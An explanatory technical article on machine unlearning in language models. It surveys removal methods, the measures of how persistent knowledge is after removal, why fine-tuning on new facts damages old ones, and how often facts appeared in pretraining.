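# Why Some Knowledge in Language Models Resists Fine-Tuning, and What That Means for Removing It

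## What fine-tuning changes and how removal is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the preceding text. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to remove part of that knowledge, such as a person's home address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or instructions for making a weapon. Some facts disappear after a little further training, even on unrelated material, while others remain after attempts to delete them or can be removed only along with much else.

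In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. After each batch, an optimiser shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a much smaller and more selective set of text, such as model dialogues or a company's documents. It changes weights that also carry other knowledge, so it can add a fact, overwrite one, or damage one that appears nowhere in the new text.

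Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses 862 such triples about 100 made-up people, one of which is that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry. A model contains no table of triples, but experimenters can measure whether it gives the object a high probability after some wording of the subject and relation. As an example for the rest of this section, suppose we want to remove the invented fact (Teodora Vass, plays, oboe) from a model that gives "oboe" a probability of 0.90 after the question "Which instrument does Teodora Vass play?"

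### The objective and the basic methods

Unlearning means further training, or a direct change to the weights, that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and keep the rest. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the examples to keep form the retain set. Most methods that work by training minimise one sum, which Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, and many others write in the same way:

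total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

Each loss is an average over its own set. The retain loss is usually the standard training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right tokens, so keeping it low keeps the wanted answers probable. λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which adjusts a model's weights to increase the loss that ordinary training reduces. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it to lower the probability of passages that a model could recite. They saw little harm to the model's other abilities when it forgot small batches of text, but substantial damage when it forgot many passages at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attributed the damage to the loss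 itself. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing on the weights about as strongly after the model has forgotten the text as before, and the model eventually produces gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts a floor under the loss. Write p for the current probability of the target answer and p₀ for its probability before unlearning began. The NPO loss is

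(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

with β a positive setting. This can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent one times a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which shrinks as the answer fades. With β = 1 the weight starts at 1, and by the time "oboe" has dropped from 0.90 to 0.10 it is down to 0.2. As β approaches zero the weight stays near 1 throughout and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

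*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objects to using p₀ as a baseline. Early in the run, NPO pushes down weakly and firmly held answers about equally hard, which wastes effort on the weakly held ones and does too little to the others. The paper's alternative, SimNPO, replaces p₀ with an adjustment for answer length. For an answer of n tokens, the loss becomes (2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/n)).

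Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the target with "I don't know" or some variant of it. The forget loss is the ordinary training loss on these replies, and it doesn't directly penalize the old answer.

Task-vector subtraction, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, works on the weights themselves. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and moves the original the opposite way:

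new weights = original − α × (copy − original)

The factor α sets the strength. One test targeted a behaviour rather than a fact. Subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments cut the toxic share of GPT-2 Large's output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent cut the toxic share to zero but raised perplexity to more than ten billion.

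### The ideal: a model that never had the data

Under the classical definition, removal succeeds completely if the model behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) states this formally. Let D be the training data and F the part to remove. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models.

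To meet this standard, a model must keep its other knowledge, but it need not fail every question about the removed material. A model that never processed a news article can still guess some of what was in it. On MUSE, a benchmark built partly on news articles, Fan and colleagues report that the original model scored 62.9 on questions about the articles to be forgotten, while a model retrained without them scored 33.3. Gradient ascent reduced the score to zero on both the forgotten and the retained articles. A zero on the forget set therefore doesn't prove good unlearning, and here it is further from the retrained model's score than a modest score would be.

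Retrained models are rare because they are expensive to produce. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single training run of a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Retraining also requires the full original data and a list of the documents that carried the fact. Nobody can draw up that list for hazardous knowledge, because much of what helps a weapon-maker is spread across ordinary chemistry and biology. Yoon and colleagues conclude that removing such knowledge is a different problem and should have a different name. Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for both problems, so readers have to check what each paper compares its result with.

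One way to reduce the computation is to use invented knowledge and add it during fine-tuning. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on them. Producing a reference model that was never trained on some of these authors then takes only another round of fine-tuning. For each question, they compute a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 means that the test doesn't find a significant difference at the usual threshold. However, these clean comparisons mostly concern facts added in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists reliance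 on synthetic, fine-tuned knowledge among the main pitfalls in evaluating models that handle both images and text.

Unlearning methods that use gradients from the forget set alone also face a theoretical obstacle. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) considered two simple linear models trained in two stages on the same data, but in opposite orders. They proved that gradient ascent makes the gap between the models' predictions grow exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one can stay close to the retrained model. Training order also mattered in their experiments on language models. They fine-tuned each base model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of a set of safety refusals, and then unlearned the refusals. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, one epoch of gradient ascent cut the average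 log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 when that set had come first, and by 0.18 when it had come last. The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't cover methods that also train on retained data, which is what a positive λ does.

When no retrained model exists for comparison, researchers use other measures. Jang and colleagues, for example, counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced text from outside its training data.

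### Four measures of stickiness

Sticky knowledge is knowledge that persists after training meant to remove or change it. Researchers test for persistence in at least four ways, which can give different results.

**Resistance to removal at a given loss of wanted knowledge.** A developer can remove any fact by damaging the model enough, so difficulty of removal means little unless we also state how much wanted knowledge is lost with the target. Suppose that the model's average score on the retain set is 0.80 and the developer will let it fall to 0.76. If an NPO run that stops at that point lowers the model's score on Teodora Vass's oboe from 0.90 to 0.10, the fact isn't sticky by this measure. It would be sticky if the same run had lowered that score only to 0.85.

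The measured damage from removal depends on which knowledge is tested. When Maini and colleagues removed 5% of their invented authors from Llama-2-7B, scores dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general world facts. An average across such tests can hide a large loss. When Fan and colleagues tested SimNPO on the same benchmark, it reached a forget quality of 0.99, practically indistinguishable from the reference model, and overall utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.58. But on the retained invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54.

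Collateral damage does not rise evenly as more knowledge is removed. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* tested task subtraction in image models at increasing strengths. At half strength, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, it fell by 35.2 points on the target and by 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Beyond that, target and control accuracy fell in parallel, and near complete erasure, removing the last eight points of target accuracy lowered control accuracy by twenty-five points. Two facts can therefore look equally removable when little collateral damage is allowed and quite different when more is allowed.

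**Survival when the model is trained on something else.** Suppose the original model, before any unlearning, is fine-tuned on 2,000 customer-service dialogues that never mention Vass, and the probability of "oboe" falls from 0.90 to 0.40. This is collateral forgetting, since the training didn't target the fact, and by this measure too the fact isn't sticky. Deliberate removal trains the model directly against the answer, whereas unrelated training weakens the answer only if it happens to change the weights the fact depends on.

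Krishnan and colleagues saw such losses when they trained small models on invented biographies and then made them unlearn who employed one group of people. Accuracy on questions about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set fell by 25%, while accuracy at completing those people's biographies fell by only 10%. Work on collateral forgetting often sorts facts into Known facts, which the model gets right at least sometimes across sampled prompts, and Unknown facts, which it never gets right.

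**Survival in another form of question.** The unlearned model now gives "oboe" a probability of 0.10 when asked directly. When offered a choice of oboe, cello, trumpet and harp, it still picks the oboe with probability 0.88, compared with 0.95 before unlearning and 0.25 for a blind guess, so the fact is sticky by this measure.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tests unlearning on facts about well-known real people. Refusal training lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank items and 5% on multiple choice, because it had taught the model to refuse in a particular format. Gradient ascent carried over better, but its reduction still fell from 49% on fill-in-the-blank items to 20% on multiple choice. The paper's explanation is that training had made the words of the answer less likely, while a multiple-choice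 item requires only a letter.

The effects of unlearning on recitation and question answering can differ just as widely. On the MUSE news articles, according to Fan and colleagues, NPO cut the score for reciting the text from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the ideal of 20.8 set by the retrained model. It cut the score for answering questions about the same articles only from 62.9 to 56.9, about a fifth of the way to the retrained model's 33.3.

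**Relearning speed.** The last test is to retrain the unlearned model and measure how quickly the fact returns. Suppose four training steps on the Vass fact bring "oboe" back to 0.80, while a comparable model that never learned the fact needs forty. The fact is then sticky by this measure too, although it seemed nearly gone when the model was asked a plain question.

Relearning tests need a control model, because any model will learn a fact from text that states it. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned and retrained image generators the same 50 steps of relearning. The unlearned models recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained control did for handwritten digits, but every unlearned model recovered more for faces. A model's behavior right after unlearning didn't predict whether it would recover more or less than the control.

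For language models, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that one training pass over the forget set often restored most of the performance lost in a single round of unlearning. Accuracy on that set was 78.9% before unlearning, and it returned to about 77% for two of the six methods tested. Training on retained or unrelated text also restored performance, but more slowly. Unrelated text can't supply the missing facts, so recovery from it is the stronger evidence that removal often only hides knowledge, a conclusion that a larger body of work also supports.

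Even when two methods match on forgetting and on side effects, one may remove knowledge more durably than the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared checkpoints with almost identical accuracy on the forget set and similar prediction loss on ordinary text, and they still differed in how much accuracy came back after relearning. Knowledge about the oboe is thus easy to remove by two of the tests and hard to remove by the other two, so a claim that some kind of fact "resists unlearning" should specify the test.

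### Norm-AUC: one number for the trade-off

Measured resistance to removal depends on how much damage to the retained facts is accepted. Wu and colleagues summarise results across all levels of damage in one number, the area under the normalised forget-retain curve, or Norm-AUC. They run an unlearning method at a series of strengths and record the average scores on the target facts and the retained facts each time. They divide each average by its value before unlearning, so that both start at 1, then plot the retained score against the target score and take the area under the curve.

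A small example shows how to read the result:

| Strength of removal | Target score | Retained score | Target, normalised | Retained, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At medium strength each score has lost half its starting value, and at full strength each has lost all of it. The points lie on the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5. A Norm-AUC of 0.5 therefore means that target and wanted knowledge disappear at the same proportional rate, so the method is damaging the model indiscriminately. If the retained score had instead been 0.72 at medium strength and 0.56 at full strength, the normalised values would be 0.9 and 0.7, and the area would rise to about 0.88. A perfect method would erase the target without losing any wanted knowledge and score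 1. A score below 0.5 means that the wanted knowledge disappears faster than the target.

Measured values are much nearer the bottom of that range. When Wu and colleagues tested facts in wordings not used in training, Norm-AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.72 across experiments. They also score facts in the exact wording used in fine-tuning, but this tests memory of the text more than access to the fact.

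Normalising makes it possible to compare models that began with different amounts of knowledge, but it hides those amounts, so the same paper also reports an unnormalised area. Averaging can also give the same score to methods that behave differently. Suppose one method halves the target score without lowering the retained score, then loses all of the retained score on the way to full removal. Another loses a quarter of the retained score by the halfway point and half by the end. Both have a Norm-AUC of 0.75, but the first is better for a developer who only needs to weaken the target, and the second is better if the target must be removed completely.

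## Why new facts are learned slowly and which old facts they damage

A model fine-tuned on new facts learns them slowly, and as it learns them, it starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. It forgets some old facts much more than others, and these differences are the clearest evidence so far of what protects a fact when a model is trained on something else.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

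The standard experiment comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, who worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. They first had to find out which facts were new to it. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts each question to the model many times. The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns triples from the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Each prompt begins with four solved examples of the same relation, and ten random choices of examples give ten prompts. For each prompt the model produces one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. The 170 answers place the fact in one of four categories:

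| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

The first three categories together make up the Known facts. The "Unknown" label is an estimate, because 160 samples will usually miss an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries. The error seems small here, since no fine-tuned model in the main comparison got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

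The categories also describe a model only at one moment. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone and then sorted all the facts again. Of 71,855 Unknown facts, 2,459 had risen to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although none of them was in the training data. Of 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, 7,144 had dropped at least one category. Some of this movement is sampling noise, but repeating the test on the original model showed that most of it is not.

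### Slow learning and late damage

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 50 epochs (passes over the data) on sets of fixed size with varying shares of Unknown facts. By the end, the model had fitted every example, but it fitted the Known examples much sooner than the Unknown ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them from the training set changed little, but they lowered accuracy later as the model learned them.

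A linear regression fitted this pattern well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted so far, each divided by the size of the training set. For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, the regression predicts 40.6% when the model has fitted all of the Known half and nothing else, and 36.4% when it has fitted everything. On questions about seven relations that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller, +3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs.

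The losses included facts the model had known well. When the training set held only Unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Long training alone doesn't explain this, because a model trained just as long on HighlyKnown facts fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied small models trained on invented biographies. When asked about a person absent from its training data, such a model assigned high probability to a wrong answer instead of spreading probability across the possible answers. Fine-tuning on new people had to undo these false answers first, which slowed learning. In the first few hundred steps, performance on the old people collapsed while the model learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies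 into the fine-tuning data helped performance on the old people recover later but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetical reason why new facts are learned slowly. Suppose the internal representations of all subjects share a component of strength α, and training minimises the average loss over n new facts. The error on one new fact then changes that fact's own representation with weight 1/n, while the part of the error common to all the new facts changes every representation, old and new, with weight α. In the paper's simulations n is 128 and α is 0.5, so the common part has 64 times the weight. A model therefore quickly learns what kind of answer the new questions take, but only much later learns which answer belongs to which subject.

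### New facts do the damage, not fine-tuning itself

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated their experiment on newer models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained this model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% within two epochs, as the model picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Without Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% when trained with Unknown facts and 95–97% when trained without them.

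Less firmly known facts fell further. In the small model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts dropped from about 64% to 43%.

The next experiment trained only some of the weights. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

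| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out old facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Attention-only training kept the old facts because it failed to teach the new ones, so this table doesn't show that attention layers are safe to train. When Kaplan and colleagues trained just part of each feed-forward layer, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the old. In the two larger models, training the whole attention block caused forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to a single matrix within it to avoid this. The amount of forgetting is more closely related to how much new knowledge the model acquires than to which type of layer is trained.

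Self-distillation weakens that link. The developer trains the model for one epoch on Known facts, freezes a copy as the "teacher", and continues training the original on the full mixture, with a penalty when its output probabilities depart from the teacher's. The model then learned 93.4% of the new facts and still answered 90.8% of the held-out questions, about 2 points below the peak. Methods that limit changes to the weights rather than the outputs left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. Self-distillation also helped on Alpaca, an instruction-tuning dataset in which facts occur only incidentally. Accuracy there fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation, though the test had only 229 questions.

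### Behaviour, capacity or interference

The three main explanations for the forgetting lead to different predictions. Gekhman and colleagues favoured a behavioural explanation, in which training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to make answers up. If so, unknown facts should do similar harm whatever they are about. The second explanation is capacity. If new facts compete with old ones for limited storage, losses should be widespread and should grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs only the old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

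Kaplan and colleagues separated the three with invented places. They trained a model to answer which country each place was in, using real countries chosen at random as the answers. Half of the experiments used names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with identifiers at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The results were similar when invented countries or random labels replaced the real countries, with accuracy falling by 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

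They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each kind were to those of real cities, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Then they trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts, in points |
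|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The behavioural explanation fits these results poorly, because all four conditions rewarded the model equally for answering questions whose answers it couldn't have known. It accounts for at most the few points lost with identifiers. The evidence against the capacity explanation is weaker. Choosing among about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million such answers take fewer than eight million bits, which is little for a network with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment shows that capacity wasn't the problem in this model, but it doesn't show what happens in a model that is nearly full.

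The invented names resemble real ones both in spelling and in what they seem to refer to, so we can't tell from these results which resemblance matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, varied wording and meaning separately, though for whole tasks rather than names. They trained a model on a reasoning task about people new to it, then tested it on rewritten versions about people it had already learned about. Performance fell by 18.8% when both the wording and the meaning stayed close to the original, and by 16.6% when the wording stayed close but the meaning changed. When the wording changed, the losses were 6.7% with the same meaning and 5.9% with a different one. In this setting, at least, the damage depended much more on similar wording than on similar meaning.

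Dang and colleagues propose another mechanism. As the share of unknown facts rose, their models attended less to the person's name while producing the answer, and a penalty that held the attention layers' outputs steady reduced the damage to questions of the same type. This conflicts with Zucchet and colleagues' findings in smaller models, where attention patterns barely changed and a network without any attention layers reproduced the collapse. The freezing experiment does not settle the question. Training only the feed-forward layers caused the full loss, but changes in those layers alter the input to later attention layers, and so can redirect attention without changing the attention layers' own weights.

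### Forgetting in an associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with a simplified model of how a network stores facts. It gives each subject x a vector k(x), its key, and each answer y a vector u(y). Both have d dimensions, and for simplicity all have length 1. The memory is a single matrix, the sum of one term for each stored fact:

W = u(Italy) k(Milan)ᵀ + u(Japan) k(Osaka)ᵀ + …

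To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate y and returns the highest:

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

If all the keys were perpendicular to one another, and all the answer vectors were too, "Italy" would score 1 for Milan and every other country would score 0. A real network holds far more facts than it has dimensions, so its keys overlap and each stored fact slightly changes the scores of others.

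Now train this memory on a new fact, that Bergadena is in Greece. The loss is −log p(Greece), where the probabilities p come from the scores by the usual softmax rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of y is p(y) − 1 for Greece and p(y) for every other country. Since the score of y depends on W through u(y) and k(Bergadena), the gradient with respect to W is [ū − u(Greece)] k(Bergadena)ᵀ. Here ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. One step against the gradient with learning rate η therefore adds

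ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

This is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, just like each term already in the memory. Its effect on Milan follows by putting Milan's key in:

change in the score of y for Milan = η × u(y)·[u(Greece) − ū] × ρ

where ρ = k(Bergadena)·k(Milan) is the key overlap. The answers determine how hard the new fact pushes, and the key overlap determines how much of the push reaches Milan. For example, let the answer vectors be perpendicular, and suppose that the model at first considers Greece and Italy equally likely for Bergadena. The step then cuts Italy's lead over Greece in the Milan question by exactly ηρ. With η = 0.1, that is 0.07 at an overlap of 0.7 and 0.01 at an overlap of 0.1.

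Milan's margin m is the score of "Italy" minus the score of its strongest competitor. A single step rarely wipes it out, but fine-tuning makes thousands. Kaplan and colleagues split the total effect of M new facts into a systematic push and a random fluctuation. Under their assumptions the systematic push stays bounded however large M becomes, and fades as the model learns the new facts. The fluctuation arises because answer vectors aren't quite perpendicular: the product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has variance 1/d. Each new fact therefore nudges Milan's scores up or down by an amount of order ηρ/√d. As in a random walk, the nudges partly cancel while their variances add up, so the variance of the total is at most a constant times η²S/d, with

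S = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M² = M × the mean squared overlap

S is the accumulated overlap. The model forgets Milan's country when the disturbance in favour of some competitor exceeds m. If the disturbance is roughly normal in distribution, then

probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function. A larger margin or more dimensions make forgetting less likely, and a higher learning rate or more accumulated overlap makes it more likely.

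Because the accumulated overlap S is under a square root, doubling the margin offsets four times as much overlap, since 2m / (η √(4S/d)) equals m / (η √(S/d)). For example, 10,000 new facts that each have an overlap of 0.3 with Milan give S = 900. A fact with twice Milan's margin would be equally safe at S = 3,600, which could come from 40,000 new facts with the same overlap or 10,000 with an overlap of 0.6. Popular subjects may have large margins but also many close neighbours, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether popularity protects a fact.

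This account fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts, whose margins are presumably small, since changing the prompt can change the answer. It also explains why self-distillation works better than limiting the size of ΔW. The disturbance consists of changes to output scores, which self-distillation penalises directly, while a size limit restricts ΔW regardless of which old keys the update overlaps.

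### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation treats each new fact as one small step and leaves out how the steps affect one another. It holds the keys fixed, although Kaplan and colleagues saw the representations of held-out subjects drift during training. It assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers matches the old fact's, but in the experiments thousands of places had the same country as their answer. It also treats the answer vectors as random, and its final step replaces the true distribution with a normal one and drops the systematic push. The paper extends the argument to facts spread over several layers, but presents it only as a way to predict which of two conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much.

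The four kinds of name fall in the predicted order when the number of facts is fixed, but the prediction fails across different numbers of facts if we use the measured cosines as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 give an accumulated overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't give more than 10,000. The identifiers should then do far more damage, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Probably much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and has little to do with retrieving a particular fact.

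The systematic push also matters more than the formula suggests. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's birthplaces, employers and other attributes drawn from a separate list. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people. When the new people's attributes came from both lists, accuracy on both old groups declined slowly. When they came only from B's list, accuracy on group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

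The associative memory can account for this. If the new answers cover all the candidates evenly, each candidate's score rises by about the same amount and the ranking holds. If they all come from one list, every new fact raises the scores of answers on that list, and this affects all old subjects because their keys share a component. Group A's answers are on the other list, so they fall in the ranking. The recovery depends on a normalisation step that rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. A large common shift then leaves little room for what distinguishes one subject from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, this hurts its predictions about them too, so training reverses the shift. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the scores from each of group A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

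When OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented language model, was trained on facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, its recall of real facts collapsed and recovered in the same way. Recall did not recover when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of company, so the common shift stays useful and training does not undo it. Yet removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the lost facts, so even this lasting decline was mostly a loss of access. Results from Dang and colleagues also suggest a loss of access, since a small batch of known facts at the end of training restored accuracy even on types of question that the batch did not include.

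These results qualify the finding that the type of answer hardly matters. Kaplan and colleagues compared total losses, whereas Palit and colleagues tracked forgetting over time and found that the new answers affect when old facts disappear and whether they return. The two studies agree about keys, and in the simulations, weakening the component that all keys share slowed the collapse, while removing it left only gradual forgetting.

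### Why deliberate removal is different

The same equations give a different result when a developer tries to remove a chosen fact, which none of these experiments did. Suppose the developer applies gradient ascent to the Milan question. The update uses Milan's own key, so the overlap is 1, and each step lowers "Italy" relative to its competitors. The steps add up instead of partly cancelling, so the developer can eventually eliminate even a large margin, though it takes longer than a small one.

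Close neighbours expose Milan to accidental damage when the model learns new facts. When a developer deliberately removes the fact about Milan, the neighbours are also at risk, because the update lowers "Italy" for Turin in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' keys. The developer then loses wanted knowledge or has to train further to protect it. A fact with many close neighbours could therefore be easily damaged when the model is trained on something else, yet hard to remove without harming other knowledge. This prediction follows from the simplified memory, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test it.

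Accidental forgetting is also a poor guide to whether removal will last. In the experiments, a fact mostly counts as lost when the model stops giving the right answer, but a developer removing a fact needs it not to come back. Old facts that OLMo 2 1B lost early in fine-tuning came back after more training on invented people alone.

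## How often a fact appeared in pretraining

Language models answer questions about common facts more accurately than questions about rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) documented this for models of that time in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each quiz question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. The "long tail" in the title refers to the many facts that only a few documents mention.

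Newer models show the same pattern. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three popularity groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata and measured recall, the share of reference facts that a model produced. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% for both the least popular and middle groups and 47% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35%, 37% and 47%, from the least to the most popular group. However, the share of GPT-5.4's statements that were correct fell with popularity, from 69% to 62%.

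Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared counts to find which best predicts what a model knows. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after labelling every mention they could find of each entity, including nicknames and pronouns. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than the number mentioning either one alone, and better than Wikipedia page views. The models correctly answered 66% of questions about pairs that often occur together, but only 7.4% of the whole question set, which consists mostly of rare facts. Making the models larger helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and did little for the rest.

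All of this concerns learning. A fact that a model learned well may or may not be hard to remove.

### Removing frequent and infrequent facts

Krishnan and colleagues tested removal with biographies of 10,000 invented people, each giving a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. The biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers trained four small models on all the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people. From these, the models learned to answer questions about the other half, scoring around 80% by the end of training whether or not a person's biography was one of the more frequent ones.

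The researchers then unlearned one attribute at a time. They trained only against the questions and answers about one group, and used questions about the retained half to limit the damage. The biographies weren't used in this training, so asking the model to complete one tests whether the fact survives in another form. When they used gradient ascent to target employers in the smallest model, its accuracy on questions fell below 20% at a similar pace for people who had appeared often in pretraining and those who had appeared rarely. But it still scored about 20 points higher on completing the biographies of people who had appeared often.

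The frequency effect appeared at all four model sizes, from 20 million to 210 million parameters, and with SimNPO as well as gradient ascent. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while losing the answers to questions, and Krishnan and colleagues conclude from this that true erasure gets harder as models grow. But the comparison is confounded, because for the two larger models they used less than half the learning rate and put more weight on the retained facts. Gentler removal would also leave more biographies intact.

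Refusal training was the exception. It never lowered accuracy on biographies below 98% for either group, so there was no removal for frequency to affect. The phrase "I don't know" never appeared in pretraining, so the models very likely just memorised it as a reply.

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how often each fact's subject and answer occur within 200 tokens of each other, then sorted the facts of each kind into three equal groups by this count. They removed either the most or the least frequent group while training on the middle group to preserve it.

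| Kind of fact | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed questions based on Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

When the model lost the same amount of its other abilities, its accuracy on reworded questions fell less for the high group than for the low group. Where accuracy for the high group did fall as far, the model could still recognise the right answer, scoring at least 99% when shown a question with its correct answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The low group lost more on both tests in every experiment.

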